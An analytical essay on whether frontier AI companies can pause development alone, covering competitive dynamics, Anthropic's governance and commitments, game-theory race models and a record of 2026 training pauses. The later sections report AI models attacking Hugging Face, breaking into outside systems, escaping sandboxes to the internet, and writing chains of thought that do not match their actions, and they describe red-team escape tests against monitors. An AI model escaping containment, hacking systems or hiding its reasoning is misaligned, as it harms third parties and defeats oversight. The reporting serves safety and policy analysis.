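The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, looks like learning of this kind. OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek had one, R1, that scored higher on Epoch's index than OpenAI's o1-preview, and Google and Anthropic also had reasoning models on the index by the end of February 2025. Reasoning models mattered because the frontier has gained 14 points a year with them, against 6 without them. If the rivals copied the idea, a pause at OpenAI in the summer of 2024 might have kept the whole industry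 at the slower rate for a while. But the rivals may already have been working on it, and the dates are consistent with either explanation.

Zvi reported in October that distillation had taken place fraudulently and on a massive scale, and that OpenAI had fixed a flaw in its API, the interface through which outside programs use its models. If a leader stopped training, its released models would still be on sale, and followers could keep learning from them until they approached the same level. If a leader delayed its releases, followers would immediately lose access to its newest material, even if it kept training.

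Chips limit how fast some rivals can go. The United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which gives it a lead of about seven months, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China and had never been money. Such a company would not get more chips if Anthropic stopped training, so its *r* would probably not go far above 1. Google is less constrained, since it has enough computing capacity to rent some to Anthropic.

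*r* could rise above 1 if customers and staff move from the company that stops to the ones that do not. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its prospectus came from models less than six months old. Some of this came from customers upgrading from one Claude model to the next. They could not do that during a pause, so Anthropic would not necessarily lose four-fifths of its revenue in six months. But customers can leave quickly. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and had no long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

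Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, after growing by 145% in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Claude models compared less well with OpenAI's, though he notes that some people blame the season. Growth picked up again after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. If a few months with slightly worse models can slow growth this much, a year without a new model would presumably slow it more, and rivals could put some of the money they gained into training.

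There is less evidence about how stopping would affect a company's staff. Anthropic lists failure to keep key employees among its business risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Researchers who want to train the best models would have a reason to leave a company that had stopped, and they would take their knowledge with them. Others, perhaps including some who signed the July letter, might stay or join because it had stopped.

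None of this is enough to calculate *r*. For a pause of a few months, 1 seems the safest assumption, because rivals can still copy the models already on sale and it takes time for new customers to help them build new ones. For a pause of a year or more, *r* could end up far above or below 1.

### Who could overrule an executive who stopped

Could Amodei or Altman keep his company paused even for the four or five months that the September figures allow? Anthropic's arrangements are easier to check because it had to describe them to investors before it listed on Nasdaq on November 19.

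Anthropic's shareholders could not simply replace Amodei. According to Zvi, one special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues, and the founders decide together how to vote it. Amodei and his six co-founders own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Public shareholders can vote but will lose whenever the founders disagree with them, which is why a columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says they will have no voice. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself warned that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

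Amodei would still need some people to agree with him. His co-founders share control of the special vote, and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Zvi sees the Trust as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety, so it seems unlikely to order a stop if the founders want to continue.

Anthropic's legal form gives some help to an executive who wants to stop. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated purpose, which is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Directors can therefore give up some profit for safety and say that they are doing their job. But they have no duty to pause, and since the purpose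 includes developing advanced AI, a shareholder could argue that a company which stopped for good had abandoned it. Antitrust law is a problem for companies that agree with each other to stop, but not for one that decides by itself.

Less has been disclosed about OpenAI. According to Yeni Şafak, it plans to go public in 2027. Altman says being private gives the company freedom, which it may then lose unless its founders also keep voting control.

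### Contracts and money

The barriers at Anthropic are mostly commercial, and the largest is what it owes for computing. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), The Wall Street Journal counted $475 billion of agreements over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The Korea Times gives nearly $900 billion. The totals probably differ because they include different contracts, since Yeni Şafak reports firm commitments of at least $417 billion and says that cancellable or planned contracts could almost double that.

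These contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for the computers whether or not it uses them, but not to train a new model. During a pause, it could keep earning money by using the same chips to run the models it already sells, or it could use them for safety research.

Anthropic could also afford the bills for some time. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, $450 billion would come to between $45 billion and $65 billion a year. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised another $107 billion from the listing and an accompanying private share sale. The payments will not be even, and Anthropic has other costs, but if it signed no new contracts, it could probably get through a year's pause on the money it has, and it would also have revenue from existing models. A five-month pause is well within its means. Borrowing or raising money afterwards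 would be harder if customers had left.

Some of the money would go to a competitor, SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for the use of its chips. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once everything is running, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If Anthropic paused, it would help finance a company that was still training models, which is another way *r* might rise.

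Investors who cannot outvote the founders can still sell their shares. Anthropic closed its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, and the listing made thousands of its employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Many of the people whose support Amodei would need for a pause would therefore lose money if it lowered the share price. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which bought shares in the private sale, also supply the computing capacity or chips that Anthropic uses, so they have an interest in how much it uses.

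On Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had also told investors that it would not slow down alone, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. It warned them that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". By the end of November it had nevertheless delayed some training and releases, and adopted its 14-day rule, without waiting for the rest of the industry, though these steps were far smaller than a six-month halt.

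Anthropic gets almost all its income from AI. Google and Meta could bear a long pause more easily, because their large advertising revenues do not depend on having the newest model. If Sacks is right about who is at the frontier, a pause by the companies with the most money to fall back on would do the least to slow AI progress.

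## Does stopping alone hurt only the company that stops?

A company that pauses alone takes all the losses from the pause. Customers may switch to newer models, some researchers may leave, and the company will have less influence over the rest of the industry. If its rivals carry on, much of the danger it was worried about remains. This is the main objection to a unilateral pause, and it comes largely from people who think the danger is real.

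Favaro and Clark made a version of this argument in June, when they wrote that one company's pause would mainly change who leads. Several signers of the July letter described competitive pressure in statements that thezvi collected. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition by default rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described incentives to go as fast as possible despite the risks. Another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, liked the letter because it asked the government for something the labs cannot do on their own. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, fears an international race in which "we will all lose together".

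Carroll's fear that everyone will lose the race complicates the objection. If that is likely, a company that drops out gives up a share of gains that may never come. Whether dropping out is worthwhile then depends on how much it reduces the danger.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two equally matched companies each decide once whether to race or stop, without knowing the other's choice. The prize for developing powerful AI safely is worth *V*. A lone racer takes all of it, and two racers split it. A catastrophe destroys the prize and leaves each company with a loss of *D*, whether or not it raced. The chance of catastrophe is *p*₁ if one company races and *p*₂ if both do. If both stop, each gets 0.

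A company that races against a racing rival can expect (1 − *p*₂)*V*/2 − *p*₂*D*. If it stops, it gets no prize but still faces the catastrophe its rival may cause, so it can expect −*p*₁*D*. Stopping is better when

(*p*₂ − *p*₁)*D* > (1 − *p*₂)*V*/2

The left side is the expected harm to itself that the company prevents by stopping, and the right side is the expected prize it gives up. Against a rival that has stopped, racing brings (1 − *p*₁)*V* − *p*₁*D* and stopping brings 0, so stopping is better when

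*p*₁*D* > (1 − *p*₁)*V*

The examples below use the illustrative values *V* = 100 and *D* = 1,000. Each cell gives the company's payoff, then its rival's.

Suppose first that *p*₁ is 8% and *p*₂ is 10%.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Company races** | −55, −55 | 12, −80 |
| **Company stops** | −80, 12 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would prefer stopping together, which gives each a payoff of 0, to racing together, which gives each −55. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the objection is strongest here. A company that stops alone makes itself 25 worse off, raises its rival's payoff from −55 to 12, and reduces the chance of catastrophe by only two percentage points.

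Now let *p*₁ be 10% and *p*₂ 12%.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Company races** | −76, −76 | −10, −100 |
| **Company stops** | −100, −10 | 0, 0 |

A lone racer now expects to lose 10, so a company would stop if it knew its rival would too. If it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Both companies can get stuck racing, with a payoff of −76, even though neither wants to be the only one racing.

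Finally, let *p*₁ be 12% and *p*₂ 20%.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Company races** | −160, −160 | −32, −120 |
| **Company stops** | −120, −32 | 0, 0 |

Stopping is now better whatever the rival does. A company that stops alone can still expect to lose 120, but it could expect to lose 160 if it kept racing. Its rival gains much more from the stop, with its expected loss falling from 160 to 32. An executive might resent that, but it is no reason to keep racing.

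The tables show payoffs only for the two companies, but people outside them also face the catastrophe. One company stopping alone lowers their risk in all three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They might therefore want a company to stop even when racing has the higher payoff for the company itself.

With these stakes, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once *p*₁ passes one in eleven, or about 9%. If a rival is racing, however, a company's decision depends less on the total danger than on how much of it the company would remove by stopping. When *p*₂ is 20% or less, the company should stop only if that would cut the risk by at least four to five percentage points. Suppose catastrophe is 51% likely if both race and 50% likely if only one does. Racing is worth −485.5 and stopping −500, so a company that looks only at its own payoffs keeps racing, even though it thinks catastrophe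 is about as likely as not.

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, *D* drops out of the comparison, and no catastrophe is large enough to make a company stop alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players also race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the winner gains so much more than the runner-up.

With other numbers, each company wants the other to be the one that stops. If *p*₁ is 8% and *p*₂ is 20%, a company whose rival is racing does better by stopping (−80) than by racing (−160). But a company whose rival has stopped does better by racing (12) than by stopping (0), so a company that stops gives its rival a good reason to continue.

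### Would the others follow?

Geoffrey Irving denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, both because of the danger and because others could much more easily follow a lab that stopped. The danger alone could take the companies out of a prisoner's dilemma, since with the stakes above, a 9% chance of catastrophe from a lone racer is enough. That would not show that stopping alone is rational, because in an assurance game a company that expects its rival to race should race too.

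Irving's point about others following can fill this gap. If one company in the assurance game stops first and its rival can see this, the rival gets 0 by stopping and −10 by continuing, so it stops too. The first company then gets 0 instead of −76. Even if the first company is unsure how its rival will react, stopping first is worthwhile if it thinks the chance that the rival will follow is above 24%.

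In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would see the stop and carry on, because racing alone is worth 12. But that incentive is not large. If resignations, public anger or hostile legislation reduced the payoff of racing alone by more than 12, the rival would stop as well. Irving seems to have this kind of social pressure in mind, since he wrote, in a passage thezvi quotes, that one lab's stopping makes it "more peer-compatible" for others to stop. If so, his claim is partly that a stop changes the payoffs, which a fixed table cannot show.

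*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability, is not in the racer's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race. The paper is replying to supporters of racing, who it grants see a prisoner's dilemma.

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), comes closest to a formal test of Irving's argument. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits, but once both stop, they can safely keep selling what they have. At some point, the added risk of disaster from further progress exceeds the proportional increase in profits it brings a firm. If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that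 stops there knows that its rival will notice, find that continuing alone isn't worth the risk, and stop too.

If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops loses ground while the danger continues. Racing forever can then become an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course on its own. In one example, where disaster arrives after one period of racing on average, this happens only if the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive, so slow news would hardly be an obstacle to stopping in a race that dangerous.

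Mistrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If that fear is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. But in the same example, with instant news, about a 5% chance that the rival would stop in response is enough to make stopping first worthwhile, because each firm values a future in which both have stopped more than eight times as much as the race.

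These results support Irving's argument under the conditions he describes, since the example assumes that disaster arrives at twice the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits. The results depend on firms stopping permanently, which no leading company has offered to do. Fudenberg and Koh say their limit on the race no longer holds if firms can resume. They also suspect that if every firm near the frontier adds to the risk, one firm's exit could make racing safer for the others and embolden them.

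### Slowing down and seeing what happens

A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can each change speed at any time, anywhere from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In the model, disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research.

Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Of permanent racing and permanent joint pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the effective risk of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and only pacing is when the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*. Between these cutoffs, the firms might do either. The payoff tables show roughly the same progression. Faster safety research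 makes the technology safer and also lowers both cutoffs, which makes firms more willing to hold back.

In one numerical example, a firm slightly ahead of its rival slows to the pace of safety research, but the rival keeps racing. Once the rival catches up, the leader rejoins the race. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by never slowing. If the rival had slowed too, the leader would have got about 0.370, a gain of about 7%. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks the chance that the rival will join is more than about one in six.

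This makes the disadvantage of stopping alone look much smaller than in the payoff tables, where a company stops permanently. A leader can slow down, see what its rivals do and speed up again. But the example leaves out customers and researchers who might leave during the slowdown and never return, so a real company would probably lose more. A model also can't show whether real rivals would join in, and the companies' past pauses are better evidence of that.

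The rival must also be able to see the slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other responds. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay. Amodei's promise to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else could therefore help pacing even though it does not slow Anthropic down, provided the evaluators can tell rivals what they need to know.

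### More than one rival

The more companies there are in the race, the less each one usually achieves by leaving. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety precautions, and the highest score wins, so a team can improve its chances by skimping on safety. The winner's level of precautions determines the chance that its AI causes a disaster.

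Their main result is that every team, by making its best choice given what the others do, can be driven to take dangerous risks. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. The enmity between teams, *e*, runs from 0, when a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

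With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams, 75% with four and 50% with two. One team leaving therefore lowers the risk by only five percentage points in a field of five, but by all 50 in a field of two. Halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk from 80% to 60%, four times the reduction from one team leaving. If AI development works this way, a company worried about a crowded race might do more good by making its rivals less afraid of losing than by dropping out.

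Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams learn about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Whether this counts against letting outside evaluators into the labs depends on what the evaluators disclose. A company may cut corners if it learns that its rival is close behind, but it has less reason to race if it learns that the rival has kept its promise to pause. A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may compete more dangerously when they discover they are close. Evaluators could reduce this risk by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its unreleased models are.

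Rivals may also be less careful than the company that stops. If they are, *p*₁ may be almost as high as *p*₂, or even higher. This possibility is central to the case for careful companies staying at the frontier.

Or the companies may disagree about the danger. Suppose one company in the assurance game thinks a company racing alone has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while its rival thinks the chance is 2%. The rival expects racing alone to be worth 78 and will not stop just because the other company has. Zuckerberg, who says companies already have an incentive to train no faster than is safe, may see his own position similarly. A company facing such a rival might achieve more by publishing the evidence that frightened it than by pausing.

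### What makes it easier to hold back

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, argued that AI companies would probably prefer to take fewer risks, but that competition gives each of them a reason to spend less on safety than it otherwise would. They identified five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust in one another, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that shows restraint when others don't, small gains for one that exploits the others' restraint, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

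Most of these conditions correspond to something in the prisoner's dilemma table. A company loses 25 if it stops and its rival does not. A company that keeps racing after its rival stops gains 12. If both race, each ends up 55 worse off than if both had stopped. Trust is the company's estimate of how likely its rival is to stop. Trust alone can be enough to make a company stop in an assurance game, but not in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where a company prefers to race even if it is certain its rival will stop.

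Askell and colleagues suggested that companies correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight and reward high safety standards. No company would have to stop before taking these measures, which might reduce what a company loses by stopping or make stopping more likely to succeed. They also pointed out that being first may be worth less than people assume, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and from how the market responds. If so, a company would lose less by pausing.

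Their paper mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit, but it warns that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. That is a danger in an assurance game, where a company's choice depends on what it expects others to do. An executive who says that no company can risk stopping gives every rival a reason to expect the others to keep racing. Irving's denial that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma could do some good just by changing that expectation, if enough people at the labs believed him.

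### When restraint pays for itself

Sacks thinks slowing down would hurt the companies less than they claim. If he is right that customers and the threat of lawsuits already reward predictable models, a company has a commercial reason to slow down even if no one else does.

He has some support from people who are far more worried about AI. thezvi thinks all the labs underinvest in safety and alignment, and argues that moving resources there would be "selfishly good for the individual labs". He expects their sales would rise even if progress in raw capabilities slowed a little.

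European law is also moving in the direction Sacks prefers. According to Constantin, from December 9, 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means a person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless. An AI company selling in Europe will therefore have more to lose from a faulty model, whatever its rivals do.

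Liability works best when the victim can show what caused the harm and the company can afford to pay for it. If an AI agent destroys someone's files or a faulty medical program injures a patient, a court can put a price on the damage. The objection that stopping alone hurts only the company that stops is weak in such cases, because a company that holds back a faulty model avoids all the claims that model would have caused and does not pay for the harm its rivals do.

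Customers are a less reliable check. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers often cannot tell how safe a complex AI system is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Buyers also care about capability, as Anthropic may have found when its growth slowed. So although a company might gain customers by delaying a release for a few weeks to make a model more reliable, it might lose them by stopping for a year.

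Some victims are not customers. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake problem that could have endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as buyers. Hugging Face was similarly a bystander when OpenAI's models attacked it. Because the attack came from a test rather than a product on sale, it probably falls outside ordinary product liability, although Hugging Face might have other legal claims.

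Sacks's argument also leaves open why the companies needed his advice. If customers and courts already made a slower pace more profitable, companies seeking profit should have slowed down without it. Perhaps they have misjudged their own interests, as thezvi believes. But once they have made every delay that pays for itself, executives who still think AI is moving too fast will have to give up profit to slow it further.

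Liability is a much weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what a company owns, because a company that would already be bankrupt has no further financial reason to prevent more deaths. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, Anthropic's cash and the money from its share sales, about $239 billion in all, would cover about 24,000 deaths. Its entire market value of about $1.75 trillion would cover 175,000, and its shares would be worth far less after such a disaster. Sanders warned in his letter that AI-designed viruses could lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people. The damages for ten million deaths would be $100 trillion.

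In the two-company model, executives who count only what their company can lose might set *D* at 100 instead of 1,000. A lone racer would then expect to gain unless the chance of catastrophe was above 50%. Even with the 12% and 20% risks that made stopping best in the earlier example, each company could expect to gain 20 if both raced, compared with 0 if both stopped. Racing would suit both companies, so they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, and most of the danger would fall on other people. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that the firms in their model count only their own lost profits, and that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

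Governments could make companies carry more insurance or hold more money in reserve, so that liability would work for larger harms. The money would still not cover a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people, and nobody would be left to sue if AI killed everyone.

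## What have companies promised about stopping, and what have they done?

A company's promise to stop might prevent the worst disasters if the threat of paying damages cannot. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each published a policy describing when it would halt work on a dangerous model. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. But that same year, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped parts of their work, mostly when no policy required it.

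### The promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much harm they could do, and set safety procedures for each level. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

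This condition applied only to Anthropic's own models, and its "and/or" wording allowed the company to train a model as long as it didn't release it. Anthropic also hadn't yet written the rules for the higher levels. Unlike the top biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, these were for systems that nobody had built, and Anthropic compared writing the rules to "building the airplane while flying it". By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the commitment as one "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

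OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. It said it would rate each model's risk from low to critical in several categories, after allowing for safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or lower, and continue developing only those rated high or lower. In the second version, published in April 2025, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model with Critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards to match. In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta similarly promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. In August 2026, Sanders told the companies to keep promises of this kind.

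OpenAI's second version also covered fewer dangers. It dropped persuasion. Under the first version, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest would have counted as Critical. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found OpenAI's reasons for the change entirely unconvincing.

The same revision gave OpenAI a way to relax its safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time.

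These conditions are less strict than they look. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous system, OpenAI can argue, like a company in the two-company race, that a second such system adds little further danger. One careless developer could also be enough to loosen the safeguards of every company with a clause like this.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says that under the old policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a specified threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

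Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the company's own commitments. Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap and risk reports, and the policy provides for outside review of the reports. An appendix covers its commitments relating to competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. One of its executives was blunter, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor).

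A promise to pause only with a significant lead is much weaker than the 2023 promise. According to Epoch's September figures, OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic. If a lead of that size is not significant, the policy would not have required Anthropic to pause then, however dangerous its next model looked. The promise now applies mainly when Anthropic is so far ahead that it would lose little by stopping.

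Long before the change, one critic doubted that Anthropic meant its original promise. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's presentation of its policy was misleading in practice, because the policy "neither strictly requires pausing" nor made a pause likely. The critic still thought the policy important, because it had probably encouraged other companies to adopt similar ones.

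An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, partly confirms the criticism. The insider writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it warned in every version that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The insider also concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later abandon its commitments.

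According to the executive, one company could not keep such a promise while competing with others. OpenAI's clause about rivals, which came ten months before Anthropic's revision, gives this some support. But other companies had made promises too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks, and many companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul to write one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, notes that such frameworks have even served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Perhaps the rivals' promises were too weak to reassure Anthropic. If so, Anthropic needed stronger promises from them, and dropping its own gave them less reason to make any.

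The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic may have meant to pause as long as its rivals made similar commitments, but in 2023 it advertised the promise as unilateral and left the exception in the small print. So the criticism that it misled people seems fair, even if its executives were sincere.

The timing of the revision also looks bad. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, the same month it dropped the pledge, and it considered their hacking abilities too dangerous for a general release. It had presumably been drafting the new policy for some time, so the timing may be a coincidence. Anthropic then kept those models from most customers for four months, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it never took its safety commitments seriously, or with the view that no company can realistically act alone.

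Anthropic can also change its policy whenever it likes. The changelog in version 3.4 lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026.

In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, which amounts to a new promise. The promise does not depend on what rivals do, but it includes no threshold or test that an outsider could apply. thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic would find out in time that it was wrong, and then stop.

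### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main cases up to the end of November 2026.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Mythos-class models | About 4 months | Hacking ability | Development, and access for cyber-defence partners |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | 2 weeks | Attack on Hugging Face | Other research |
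| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | The attack, and Astra's hacking ability | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and some cyber tests | Several weeks | Break-ins by Claude models | Other training |
| Meta, by September | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
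| OpenAI, September 20 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Security testing |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Unauthorised behaviour | Work on a successor |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment | Smaller-scale research, and sales |
| Anthropic, November | General release of some frontier models | No fixed date | Weak misuse detection | Updates to existing models |

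#### Claude Mythos

Anthropic let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use the Mythos-class models until June, when it had stronger safeguards in place. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei counted this among nine decisions that had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

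Anthropic delayed only the release of Mythos, not development, but the delay gave the partners some months to find and repair software flaws before attackers could get similar help elsewhere. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such flaws.

The commercial cost is harder to find. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, and it was withholding Mythos for most of that quarter. Revenue might have grown faster if Mythos had been on sale, but a company with other popular models can evidently withhold its best one for months and still prosper.

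#### OpenAI in August

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It used the time to secure its research environments, attack them itself to find weaknesses, and expand its monitoring. It had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later restored code execution in a more restricted form.

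When OpenAI announced all this on August 18, the two-week pause was over, but the company said its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. In the meantime, it would carry out smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence that its models were aligned. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes one of the new safeguards, which is to monitor more closely a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal what they are doing.

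Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason for the hold. OpenAI had early evidence that the unreleased Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, which it considered out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

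OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 1 it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The framework let development resume once the company had specified suitable safeguards, so this does not show that OpenAI broke its promise. But OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were suitable, and it did so while revising the rules. The stop condition had sounded final in 2023, but it delayed the company by weeks at most.

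#### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, after four of its models had broken into outside systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, an error during tests with a partner had left the models connected to the internet, with access to real systems for between 10 and 34 hours at a time. Anthropic said in August that the pause had lasted several weeks.

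This was the narrowest of the training pauses. Anthropic stopped only the kinds of training most likely to go wrong and continued the rest.

#### OpenAI in September

OpenAI's next pause was broader and shorter. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement-learning training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. This puts the start on September 20. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the model's escape to September 2, but the Press Trust of India also gives September 20, so the earlier date is probably an error.

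During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They found no easy way out that would also have hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and then restarted training. The pause lasted less than two weeks and no rival joined it, but it made OpenAI's systems safer.

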